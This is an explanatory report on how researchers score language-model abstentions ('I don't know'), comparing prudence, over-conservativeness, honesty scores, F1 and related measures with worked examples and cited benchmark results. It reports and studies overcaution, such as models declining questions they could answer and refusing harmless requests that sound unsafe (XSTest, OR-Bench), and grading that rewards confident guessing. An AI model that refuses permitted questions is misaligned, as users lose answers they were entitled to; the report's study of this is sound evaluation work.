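# Scoring "I don't know": prudence, over-conservativeness and other measures of abstention against helpfulness

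## What does a score for abstention have to measure?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Many people use these chatbots to look up facts, but the models sometimes give false answers in the same confident tone as true ones, an error researchers call hallucination. One remedy is to train or prompt a model to respond with an abstention, a reply such as "I don't know", when it does not know the answer.

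When a model says "I don't know", the user avoids an error if the model would have answered wrongly, but loses a good answer if it would have answered correctly. A model can avoid almost all errors by declining most questions, but few users would call that an improvement. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that try to measure both the errors avoided and the help withheld. Some are pairs of rates and others are single numbers for ranking models, and different scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Every single-number score depends on a choice about how much an "I don't know" is worth relative to a right answer and a wrong one, though that choice may not have been deliberate.

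### Three outcomes instead of two

Developers usually test a model's factual knowledge with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. They report accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. If the model must answer every question, accuracy is a complete summary, because a model that gets 60% right must get the other 40% wrong.

When a model may decline to answer, each question ends in a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, so accuracy alone no longer determines how the remaining questions divide between wrong answers and abstentions. SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, grades abstentions separately as "not attempted". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. A model can improve on one of these aims while getting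 worse on the other.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from the company's own models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model by two points. It also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

This extends beyond one pair of models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that if a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, the best policy is never to abstain. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one has some chance of being right, so giving it has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero. This holds even for a question like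 a stranger's birthday, where a guess has one chance in 365 of being right. Of ten influential evaluations they reviewed, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

An experiment in the same paper shows how a developer who tries to reduce errors can lower a model's accuracy score. The researchers had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the question counted as an abstention. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. Kalai and colleagues also report a score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and the two scores together imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%. Accuracy reflects the 10-point loss of correct answers but not the roughly 19-point drop in errors. It fell for all four models, so the procedure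 looks like a plain loss to anyone who ranks models by accuracy.

### Known and unknown questions

Whether a model should have abstained depends on how it would have answered. Here, a question is known if the model would answer it correctly when it had to answer, and unknown if it would not. A model that may abstain can fail by answering an unknown question, which produces an error, or by declining a known one, which is a false abstention.

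Researchers cannot directly read what a model knows from its internals. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the prudence score, approximates a model's knowledge by its behaviour and treats a question as known if the model answers it correctly. The way researchers infer this label from answers affects the results, but the rough idea is enough to set out the possible outcomes.

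*Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), arranges the possible outcomes in a table with five cells. The rows show what the model should have done, and the columns show what it did. This report adds the verdicts to the survey's symbols.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model should answer** | N1: good | N2: bad | N3: bad, help withheld |
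| **Model should abstain** | (empty) | N4: bad, avoidable error | N5: good, error avoided |

The bottom left cell is empty by definition, because the model should not decline a question it can answer correctly. N1 and N5 are the two successes, and N3 and N4 are the two failures described above.

N2 contains wrong answers to questions labelled as ones the model should have answered. If the label describes the question ("an answer exists"), the model should have abstained on many of these, so they fit better in N4. N3 will then also mix abstentions on things the model knew with abstentions on things it didn't. If the label describes the model ("this model gets it right"), N2 is empty unless the model has changed since the researchers made the labels.

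*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings in Arctic research papers. Each question has two versions, one with the correct option and one with another false option in its place. Both versions include the option "I abstain from answering". The benchmark uses the survey's five cells. Abstaining when the correct option is present counts toward N3, and answering when it is absent counts toward N4.

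Eight models from the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT families were each run three times on each version. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for two of the eight models. How often a model abstained was therefore a poor guide to how well its abstentions tracked whether the correct option was present.

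Under the benchmark's rules, the 63.0% is a very high rate of false abstention. But the label in the top row means only that one of the options was correct, not that the model knew which one. ChatGPT Astra also had the highest share of correct answers among those it gave, which would fit a model that declined many findings it did not know. In that case, the model would have been right to abstain in a good part of the 63.0%. The published rates cannot show whether this happened, because nobody forced the model to answer the questions it declined. In what follows, "known" and "unknown" describe what the model knows, and a false abstention is an abstention on a question that the model would have got right.

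### Three kinds of refusal

The word "refusal" causes a second confusion because it covers several behaviours that look alike. Wen and colleagues define abstention broadly, as any refusal to answer a query, and trace the reasons for it to the query, the model's knowledge or human values. The same "I can't help with that" can therefore have any of three unrelated causes. In their formal version, a designer supplies three functions, which score how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the system should abstain completely if any of them is 0.

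**Lack of knowledge.** The survey's example is "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" The question has an ordinary answer, but Schlingensief is obscure enough that a model may have little information about him. Whether a model should answer or decline depends on how much it knows. The scores in this report measure this kind of abstention.

Some questions, such as "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?", can't be properly answered by any person or model. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) lists related cases: questions that have no documented consensus answer, leave out a key detail, have an unclear aim, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion. The right behaviour in these cases does not vary with what the model knows. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) makes the same distinction for testing. If a model with no tool for finding the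 time is asked for the current time in some village, no completion is correct, so a benchmark can grade a refusal as correct. It is harder to establish whether a model lacks a particular fact, and Ravikumar calls this an open problem for benchmark design.

The difference matters for scoring because a model that declines an unanswerable question withholds no useful answer. A test made up mostly of such questions will therefore make a cautious model look better than it is. The test gives very little evidence of how many useful answers the model would withhold in ordinary use.

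**Safety.** A model may know how to do something dangerous but decline because its developer's policy forbids an answer. As with other kinds of abstention, it can refuse too often or too rarely. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out tasks, reviews two test sets for these failures. XSTest showed that models refuse harmless requests whose wording sounds unsafe, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts, found that safer models also tend to refuse more harmless requests.

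The similarity is close enough that Wen and colleagues give one formula for both the over-abstention measure of *Alignment for Honesty* and the share of safe prompts that a model refuses. The arithmetic is fine, but the shared formula can mislead, because a model's refusal to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" is evidence about its safety training, not its knowledge of Python. Ravikumar seems right to argue that safety refusals should stay in safety benchmarks, since mixing them into a knowledge score would confound the two.

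Some replies don't fit any of the outcomes in a three-outcome scheme. The survey's example of a partial abstention declines to answer and then guesses anyway. Whoever writes the grading rules has to decide which outcome to assign to such a reply.

### Why one count is not enough

In this invented example, a base model, not yet trained or prompted to abstain, answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. We count those 60 questions as known and the other 40 as unknown. Two different methods of teaching the base model to abstain produce Model A and Model B. When either model answers a question, it gives the same answer as the base model. The last row shows a program that replies "I don't know" to every question.

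| | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions on known questions | Abstentions on unknown questions | All abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 55 | 25 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Model B | 42 | 8 | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In the survey's notation, N2 is zero throughout, because no model turns a right answer into a wrong one. The 60 known questions split between correct answers and false abstentions, so N1 = 60 − N3. The 40 unknown questions split between wrong answers and justified abstentions, so N5 = 40 − N4. Both the false abstentions N3 and the wrong answers N4 are therefore needed to fill in the table, and no other counts are.

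Accuracy here is (60 − N3)/100, so it depends only on false abstentions and stays the same whether the model answers all 40 unknown questions wrongly or declines every one. The hallucination rate, which in this report means wrong answers as a share of all questions, is N4/100, but it does not measure how many known questions the model declined.

The first and last rows show the result of optimising for only one of these failures. The base model never abstains, so it has no false abstentions, but it gets every unknown question wrong. The program that always abstains never makes an error, as Kalai and colleagues remark of an untrained model that completes everything with "I don't know", but it is useless because it abstains on every known question too. A score that counts only one failure will give its top mark to one of these two policies, and neither policy requires the model to tell what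 it knows from what it doesn't. Any useful score therefore has to count both failures.

Real models have come fairly close to both extremes. In the SimpleQA results for 2024 models that Ravikumar reprints, GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% of questions correctly and 90.5% wrongly, and declined 0.9%. Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% correctly and 19.6% wrongly, and declined 75.3%. Neither model had much of the knowledge the benchmark tests, but GPT-4o-mini, which guessed nearly every time, scored higher on accuracy.

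Models A and B are a harder case than the extremes because both have clearly learned something about when to abstain. Both decline more unknown questions than known ones, even though there are fewer unknown questions. Model A gives 13 more correct answers than Model B, but also 17 more wrong ones.

Ranking the three outcomes is not enough to decide whether model A or model B is better. OpenAI's published guidance for its models, as Kalai and colleagues summarise it, puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Nearly everyone would accept that order, but comparing the models also requires deciding how many correct answers it is worth giving up to avoid one wrong answer. A reasonable number depends on the use. In their example, an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

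## How are the prudence and over-conservativeness scores computed, and what did they show?

A developer who cannot decide how many correct answers one avoided error is worth can report the two failures side by side. Yang and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a pair of rates for this in December 2023 and presented the work in 2024 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

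*Alignment for Honesty* takes its idea of honesty from the *Analects* of Confucius, in which knowledge includes recognising what one does not know. The paper sets k(x) to 1 if the model knows the answer to question x and −1 if it does not. It sets c(x, y) to 1 if the response y is correct, 0 if it is wrong and −1 if the model abstains. A response is honest if k(x) × c(x, y) = 1, which happens only when the model correctly answers a question whose answer it knows or abstains on one whose answer it does not know.

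Yang and colleagues have to infer k(x) from behaviour, so they measure how responses change between a base model and a new model, which they have prompted or trained to abstain. They ask both models the same questions and use the base model's response as a proxy for what the model knows.

### The nine cells

Each model has three possible outcomes, so pairing them across the two models gives nine cells. In the codes below, the first letter stands for the base model's response and the second for the new model's.

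| Base model's response | New model: correct | New model: wrong | New model: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | CC | CW | CA |
| **Wrong** | WC | WW | WA |
| **Abstention** | AC | AW | AA |

The over-conservativeness score takes the questions in the top row, which the base model answered correctly, and gives the share on which the new model abstains:

over-conservativeness = CA / (CC + CW + CA)

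The prudence score takes the questions that the base model failed and the new model still cannot answer, and gives the share on which the new model abstains:

prudence = (WA + AA) / (WW + WA + AW + AA)

A good model has high prudence and low over-conservativeness. In the invented example from the previous section, Model A abstained on 5 of the 60 known questions and 15 of the 40 unknown ones, so its over-conservativeness is 8.3% (5/60) and its prudence is 37.5% (15/40). Model B abstained on 18 known and 32 unknown questions, so its over-conservativeness is 30% and its prudence is 80%. The program that always says "I don't know" gets 100% on both scores, which is the worst possible over-conservativeness, and the base model gets 0% on both, which is the worst possible prudence.

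Either score is undefined when its denominator is zero. This happens to over-conservativeness when the base model answered nothing correctly, since there are then no known questions to decline, and to prudence when the new model answers everything correctly. Two of the test sets described below contain only known or only unknown questions, and for each the paper reports only the score that applies.

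Neither formula includes WC or AC, the questions the new model has learned to answer. This is reasonable, since a model that can now answer a question has no reason to decline it, but it means prudence can change while the number of abstentions stays the same. If Model A learned to answer 10 of the 25 questions it gets wrong, its prudence would rise from 15/40 (37.5%) to 15/30 (50%).

CW, the right answers that training turned into wrong ones, is a bigger problem. It appears only in the denominator of over-conservativeness, so neither score penalizes it. If Model A gave 5 wrong answers in place of its 5 false abstentions, its over-conservativeness would improve from 8.3% to 0% and its prudence would stay at 37.5%, but it would make 30 errors instead of 25.

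Yang and colleagues report accuracy separately because training can change which questions a model can answer, and the two scores do not capture that. In this example accuracy is 55% either way. A reader could still catch the problem, because accuracy is five points below the base model's 60% and there are no false abstentions to explain the drop.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The main experiments used LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. One method required no training and used only a prompt, which told the model to answer the question and added that it was fine to apologise and decline if it did not know.

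The other methods were forms of fine-tuning, further training on a small set of example replies. The researchers took 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and sampled ten answers to each from the base model. The share of correct answers among the ten served as an estimate of how well the model knew the fact. Four methods turned these samples into training examples:

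- **Absolute** applies a cut-off. If the share of correct samples reaches a set threshold, the model trains on a correct answer. Otherwise it trains on an "I don't know" reply.
- **Confidence-Num** also puts a numerical statement of confidence in front of the answer, such as a percentage based on the share of correct samples.
- **Confidence-Verb** does the same in words, with phrases that range from doubt to certainty.
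- **Multisample** uses all ten samples. It keeps each correct one and replaces each wrong one with "I don't know", so a question that the model gets right seven times in ten appears seven times with an answer and three times with an abstention.

Raising the threshold in Absolute labels more questions as unknown, and the researchers found that this increased both prudence and over-conservativeness. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a model to answer the same questions, with no abstentions in its training data.

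### Results on trivia questions

These are the results on TriviaQA questions that the researchers had kept out of the training set, in percent:

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 73.71 |
| Fine-tuned to answer | 0 | 0 | 71.47 |
| Prompt | 33.77 | 12.50 | 64.70 |
| Absolute | 47.70 | 9.94 | 71.30 |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.91 | 10.68 | 73.34 |
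| Confidence-Num | 61.11 | 12.38 | 69.80 |
| Multisample | 67.72 | 15.89 | 68.88 |

Absolute, Confidence-Verb and Confidence-Num all have higher prudence and lower over-conservativeness than prompting, so they beat it however one weighs the two scores. This is evidence that training improved the model's choice of questions to decline, and did not only make it decline more often.

Among the four trained models, higher prudence always comes with higher over-conservativeness. No model is best on both scores, so choosing between them means deciding whether the extra caution is worth it.

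That decision is harder than it looks from the table, because the two percentages are shares of different groups of questions. Multisample scores 8.8 points higher than Confidence-Verb on prudence and 5.2 points higher on over-conservativeness, but the base model knew about 74 of every 100 questions and failed only 26. If neither model learned any new answers, Multisample declines about 2.3 more unknown questions per 100 than Confidence-Verb and about 3.8 more known ones, so it withholds more correct answers than it prevents wrong ones.

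Accuracy in these experiments is roughly a check that the model still has the knowledge it started with. It cannot be the share of questions that the model answers correctly without refusing. Multisample abstains on 15.89% of the questions that the base model got right, which should limit accuracy to 62.0% unless the model learned new answers, but the reported figure is 68.88%. New answers could explain that gap, but not a similar one on PKQA, a test set on which the base model already got everything right. Multisample abstained on 9.4% of PKQA questions and still had an accuracy of 96.2%, and the two figures add up to more than 100%.

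On that reading, the drop from 73.71% to 68.88% is a sign of damage from training. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cites Yang and colleagues as evidence that updating all of a model's parameters for honesty can hurt its question answering. It therefore trains only a small set of added parameters, which output a confidence score.

### Results on other questions

A model trained on trivia might learn only to decline certain kinds of trivia question, so Yang and colleagues tested the same models on three other datasets. Non-AmbigQA contains ordinary factual questions with a single clear answer. The team built the other two, with 1,000 questions each. PUQA ("prior unknown") contains questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have seen, and PKQA ("prior known") contains simple questions that the base model had answered correctly.

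| Method | Non-AmbigQA: prudence | Non-AmbigQA: over-conservativeness | PUQA: prudence | PKQA: over-conservativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 19.81 | 5.03 | 28.90 | 1.50 |
| Absolute | 30.98 | 9.80 | 34.20 | 8.00 |
| Confidence-Verb | 51.11 | 13.62 | 79.90 | 3.60 |
| Confidence-Num | 47.30 | 12.22 | 87.30 | 5.10 |
| Multisample | 64.73 | 24.37 | 86.20 | 9.40 |

The habit of abstaining carried over, since every trained model has higher prudence than the prompted one on both sets with unknown questions. But the trained models no longer clearly beat prompting, because the prompted model has the lowest over-conservativeness of the five on Non-AmbigQA. Training there increased both prudence and false abstentions relative to prompting.

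The comparison between Confidence-Verb and Multisample also reverses on Non-AmbigQA. The base model knew only about half of these questions (49.63% accuracy). On the same assumption as before, Multisample declines about 6.9 more unknown questions per 100 than Confidence-Verb, and about 5.3 more known ones. This trade-off favours Multisample, the more cautious method, partly because there are more unknown questions to decline than on TriviaQA. Readers need the share of known questions as well as the two rates to see this.

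PUQA and PKQA are probably the easiest test, because their questions differ in type. A model could do well by separating questions about recent scientific papers from simple general-knowledge questions, without being able to tell what it can answer. The results there look the most impressive, particularly for Confidence-Num, which declined 87% of the unknown questions and only 5% of the known ones. TriviaQA seems a better guide to how well a model tells the two apart, because it mixes known and unknown questions of the same type. On that dataset, Confidence-Num declined 61% of the unknown questions and 12% of the known ones.

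The researchers repeated the comparison with versions of LLaMA2 half and five times the size, and with chat models from other developers. Prudence again rose after training, so the effect is not limited to one model.

### Close relatives in later work

Researchers have not settled on this pair, or on any other measure. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) complain that methods for improving honesty are often tested on different models with different metrics. They cite two well-known training methods, R-Tuning and RLKF. The R-Tuning evaluation used an accuracy figure that leaves correct refusals out of the denominator, while the RLKF evaluation took the average of accuracy over all questions and a measure that also credits correct refusals, so the two results can't be compared directly.

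The basic design has lasted, with one rate for questions the model should decline and another for questions it should answer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, call these the abstention rate and the over-abstention rate. They pushed a small model, Qwen3-4B, towards abstaining by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. At some layers this made the model decline more questions about things it could not know, but it also raised the over-abstention rate. Having both rates helps because the rise in the abstention rate alone might have been mistaken for better judgement.

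These two rates do not depend on a base model's answers, because Itai and colleagues decide whether a model should abstain when they write each question. They take a question about a real novel, such as *Pride and Prejudice*, and make a second version with an invented title. The model should answer the real version and abstain on the invented one. This makes testing simple and removes the need for the nine-cell table, but it changes what counts as a false abstention. As in the Arctic benchmark, a model loses marks for admitting that it does not know an answer that exists, such as the author of a real but obscure novel. Yang and colleagues' score would not penalise that admission if the base model had got the question wrong.

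Benchmarks for models that take images or video as well as text have borrowed from the same design, sometimes without the over-conservativeness score. *MoHoBench* (2025) uses questions that cannot be answered from the picture and takes the refusal rate as its main measure of honesty. This is a prudence score alone, so a model that refused everything would get full marks on it. The benchmark also rates the reasons a model gives for refusing and the useful context it offers, and such a model might fail there. *VirtueBench* (2026), a test of video understanding, includes both answerable and unanswerable questions and reports accuracy on each. In its results, several model families hardly ever refused, and larger Qwen models generally refused more reliably than smaller ones.

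In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead divide each count by the total number of test questions. They sampled ten answers to each question about an image and labelled the question as known if at least 70% were correct. They built a test set with about 60% known and 40% unknown questions. Their "truthful rate" is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly plus the share that were unknown and that it declined.

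In one result from Song and colleagues, this sum hides a large drop in correct answers. With worked examples in its prompt, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model answered 49.6% of questions correctly and rightly declined 19.8%, for a truthful rate of 69.4%. After fine-tuning on example refusals, it rightly declined 39.8%, nearly all of the 40% it did not know, so its prudence score would be close to perfect. But correct answers fell to 27.5%, which means the model failed to answer more than half of the questions it knew. The truthful rate fell only 2.1 points, to 67.3%. That rate also doesn't separate false abstentions from wrong answers, so we can't tell from it which of the two replaced the lost correct answers. Song and colleagues got a better result from a training method that contrasts good replies with bad ones, with 42.7% correct and 33.9% rightly declined.

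### Precision, recall and a model that refuses everything

Other researchers treat abstention as a detection problem, in which the model has to pick out the questions it should decline. Recall, which is similar to prudence, is the share of those questions that it declines. Precision is the share of its abstentions that are justified. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low.

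*Stick to What You Know* (2026) applies these measures to models trained mainly on claims they already know. The version trained only on known claims had the highest F1 scores (70.4, 74.1 and 71.9) on all three parts of UnknownBench, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions. It had higher recall but lower precision than the baselines. Each trained model, like those in Yang and colleagues' tables, has a fixed balance between recall and precision because it has no confidence threshold that a user could adjust afterwards.

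An F1 around 70 can be only slightly better than the score of a model that refuses every question. If half of the questions should be declined, such a model has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how to restore a model's willingness to decline after fine-tuning on a specialised task had weakened it. Alongside F1, it reports "Refusal Δ", the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. On the part of UnknownBench about things that do not exist, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 35.46 and a Refusal Δ of 13.78 points. A baseline repair method called Rehearsal raised F1 to 67.01 but lowered Refusal Δ to 1.35 points. If the set is evenly split, a model can only get these two figures by refusing practically every question, answerable or not. The paper's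 proposed method, which resets selected neurons to their earlier values, reached an F1 of 71.90 and a Refusal Δ of 35.80 points, about 5 points above Rehearsal on F1 and 34 points above it on Refusal Δ.

*Steering to Say No* (2026) instead combines its two rates into an MB-Score, the harmonic mean of the refusal rate on questions the model should decline and one minus the refusal rate on questions it should answer. A model that refuses everything therefore scores 0. The paper tests whether vision-language models decline questions outside an assigned subject, not questions they lack the knowledge to answer, but the formula would work for either.

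The models in the running example would get the following scores. In "More known questions", each model's two rates stay the same, but the test has 600 known questions instead of 60 and still has 40 unknown ones.

| Score, in percent or points | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal Δ, either test | 29.2 | 50.0 | 0 |
| MB-Score, either test | 53.2 | 74.7 | 0 |
| F1, original test | 50.0 | 71.1 | 57.1 |
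| F1, more known questions | 28.6 | 25.4 | 11.8 |
| Truthful rate, original test | 70.0 | 74.0 | 40.0 |
| Truthful rate, more known questions | 88.3 | 70.6 | 6.3 |

On the original test, F1 ranks the program that always abstains above Model A. With more known questions, both F1 and the truthful rate reverse their ranking of Models A and B, although neither model's behaviour has changed. Refusal Δ and the MB-Score rank Model B higher on both tests because they are built only from the two rates and ignore how many questions of each kind there are. This makes them more stable, but neither score reflects that, on the larger test, Model B declines 17 more unknown questions than Model A but also 130 more known ones.

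## What does averaging the two into one honesty score reward?

Two separate rates cannot settle whether Model A or Model B is better, because Model B wins on prudence and Model A wins on over-conservativeness. Yang and colleagues therefore also report their average, the honesty score:

honesty = ½ × (prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness))

On a scale from 0 to 100, Model A scores 64.6, the average of 37.5 and 91.7. Model B scores 75.0, the average of 80 and 70. If a rate's denominator is zero, the paper sets the rate to its best value, which is 100% for prudence and 0% for over-conservativeness. A model that answers every question correctly therefore scores 100.

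If training changes only which questions a model declines, and not its answers, then the honesty score is a standard statistic called balanced accuracy. For any yes-or-no test, this is the average of the success rates on the two classes. Here the classes are unknown questions, where success means abstaining, and known questions, where success means answering. The honesty score therefore measures how well a model detects the questions it would get wrong.

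### Why guessing scores 50

A model that abstains at random on 30% of all questions declines about 30% of the unknown ones and 30% of the known ones. Its honesty score is the average of 30, for the unknown questions it declines, and 70, for the known questions it doesn't, which is 50. Any other rate of random abstention also scores 50, including never abstaining (0%) and always abstaining (100%).

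The score's main merit is that a model can only get above 50 by declining unknown questions more often than known ones, which takes some ability to tell them apart. A score below 50 means the model tends to decline the wrong questions. Medical researchers use a closely related measure, Youden's index, which adds a test's success rate on sick people to its success rate on healthy people and subtracts one. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a commentary on medical testing, interprets the index in the same way: zero means the test carries no information, and a negative value means it is misleading.

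Other single numbers can fail this check. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) proposes the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for abstaining. Models that always abstain or never abstain score 0, as they should. But in the running example, a model that tossed a coin to decide whether to answer each question would score about 49 on this measure and 50 on the MB-Score from the previous section. Readers need that baseline to interpret a score of 55 on either measure.

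### The penalty inside the average

Giving the two rates equal weight usually gives individual questions unequal weight, because the rates are shares of groups that usually differ in size.

About 74 of every 100 TriviaQA questions counted as known for Yang and colleagues' base model, and the other 26 as unknown. Declining one more unknown question raises prudence by 1/26, which adds about 1.9 points to the honesty score. Declining one more known question raises over-conservativeness by 1/74, which lowers the score by about 0.7 points. Avoiding one error therefore raises the score about 2.8 times as much as losing one correct answer lowers it.

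The general rule follows from the definitions by arithmetic. Let *a* be the base model's accuracy, *N* the number of questions, and *p* the chance that the model's answer to a particular question would be right. Abstaining on that question changes the expected honesty score by

(1 − p) / (2(1 − a)N) − p / (2aN)

The first term is the gain if the answer would have been wrong, and the second is the loss if it would have been right. The total is positive exactly when *p* is less than *a*. The break-even confidence is therefore the base model's accuracy, and a model raises its honesty score by declining every question on which it is less likely to be right than it is on average. This is equivalent to making the penalty for a wrong answer a/(1 − a) times the credit for a correct one.

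On TriviaQA the break-even confidence is about 74% and the implied error penalty is 2.8. On Non-AmbigQA they are about 50% and 1.0. The score therefore rewards a model that is 60% sure of an answer for abstaining on TriviaQA and for answering on Non-AmbigQA. This difference comes only from how hard the other questions in each test are, since the user and the harm from a mistake are the same.

The implied penalties are hard to defend when a model's accuracy is very low or very high. GPT-4o-mini, which got 8.6% of SimpleQA right, would have a break-even confidence of about 9%, so the honesty score would reward it for giving answers with a 10% chance of being correct. For a base model that got 95% of a test right, one error would weigh as much as 19 correct answers.

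Statisticians found this problem in Youden's index long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proved that choosing a medical cut-off by the index implicitly weights one kind of mistake against the other, and that the share of people who are ill determines the weights. If 25% are ill, misclassifying one ill person counts as much as misclassifying three healthy people, and the ratio reverses if 75% are ill. In an invented example, Smits applied three cut-offs to two groups of 120 people, one with 25% ill and one with 75%. The index picked the middle cut-off for both groups. When Smits counted both kinds of mistake equally, the best cut-off was the highest one for the first group and the middle one for the second. Smits points out that an oncologist would hardly consider a missed lung cancer less serious in men than in women just because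 the disease is more common in men.

Smits accepts that the index suits some settings but objects to using it by default. When a disease is rare, a screening test usually needs to miss few cases, since a false alarm only sends someone to a doctor. When the disease is common, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure, so false alarms matter more. The index shifts its weight in the right direction in both situations.

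One could defend the honesty score in a similar way. People may stop checking the answers of a model that is nearly always right, so its rare mistakes would do more damage than those of a model that everyone double-checks. A penalty that rises with accuracy would reflect this. But a model's accuracy on a benchmark also depends on which questions the researchers collected, and users don't know whether their question resembles TriviaQA or Non-AmbigQA. If a developer believes that an error does 2.8 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, it would be better to say so.

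### Multisample against Confidence-Verb

The hidden penalty determines which method scores highest in the paper's main experiment. On TriviaQA, Multisample has the highest honesty score, at 75.91, compared with 74.12 for Confidence-Verb. Yang and colleagues conclude that users can trust the Multisample model most, and say its drawback is that it declines a small portion of the questions it can answer.

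The table below converts their rates into questions per 100, assuming that answers did not otherwise change. The last column shows the difference between avoided errors and lost correct answers, weighted equally and calculated before rounding.

| Method | Honesty score | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost | Avoided minus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt | 60.64 | 8.9 | 9.2 | −0.3 |
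| Absolute | 68.88 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Confidence-Verb | 74.12 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Confidence-Num | 74.37 | 16.1 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Multisample | 75.91 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 6.1 |

Multisample loses 3.8 more correct answers than Confidence-Verb and avoids 2.3 more errors, which is a good exchange only if avoiding an error is worth more than about 1.7 correct answers. The honesty score values it at 2.8, so Multisample ranks higher. If errors and correct answers count equally, Multisample falls from first place to third. Equal weighting changes the prompted model's result even more. It scores more than 10 points above the base model on honesty, but the correct answers it loses slightly outnumber the errors it avoids.

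Confidence-Verb would also come out ahead of Multisample if prudence counted for less than about 0.37 of the average, instead of 0.5. Weighting every TriviaQA question equally would give prudence a weight of 0.26, the share of unknown questions.

On Non-AmbigQA, Multisample again has the higher honesty score, 70.18 to 68.74, and the order reverses if prudence is weighted below about 0.44. This result is easier to accept because weighting the two rates equally also weights each question roughly equally. A developer who counted errors and correct answers equally would pick Multisample for Non-AmbigQA and Confidence-Verb for TriviaQA. Multisample gets the higher honesty score on both because the score's penalty for errors is nearly three times as high on TriviaQA.

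Multisample may still be the right choice, because in many settings an error does more harm than two correct answers do good. But the conclusion that it is better depends on that judgement, which is easy to miss when the result is reported as a lead of 1.8 points.

### The objection from learned answers

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, which studies why models decline too much after training on "I don't know" examples. Methods such as Absolute label each question before training begins, but training also changes what the model can answer, so some of the labels become outdated.

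To measure this, the researchers lightly trained LLaMA3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on questions it already answered well. They then looked at 5,175 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, for which the model had given the right answer a probability below 50%. That probability rose for 69% of them, though a rise doesn't necessarily make the model's answer correct. On TriviaQA, the same amount of training improved only about 12% of the weak questions. Their method, CRaFT, drops the improving questions from the "I don't know" examples and also takes into account how consistent the model's answers are.

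The same drift is a problem for the honesty score, which also relies on labels from the base model. Zhu and colleagues show this with two hypothetical models, both starting from a base model that gets 50 of 100 questions right.

| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known, still correct | 30 | 25 |
| Known, now wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Known, declined | 10 | 15 |
| Unknown, now correct | 0 | 5 |
| Unknown, still wrong | 10 | 5 |
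| Unknown, declined | 40 | 40 |
| **All correct answers** | 30 | 30 |
| **All wrong answers** | 20 | 15 |
| **Honesty score** | 80.0 | 79.4 |

M2 gives as many correct answers as M1 and 5 fewer wrong ones, so it is better at any error penalty above zero. Yet M1 has the higher honesty score. M2 loses 5 points because it declines 5 more known questions. It has also learned to answer 5 unknown questions, but these answers are not counted directly. Removing those questions from the denominator of prudence adds only 4.4 points.

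In the second pair of invented models, M3 keeps all 50 of its correct answers and declines the other 50 questions, while M4 answers all 100 correctly. Both have an honesty score of 100, although most people would rather use M4.

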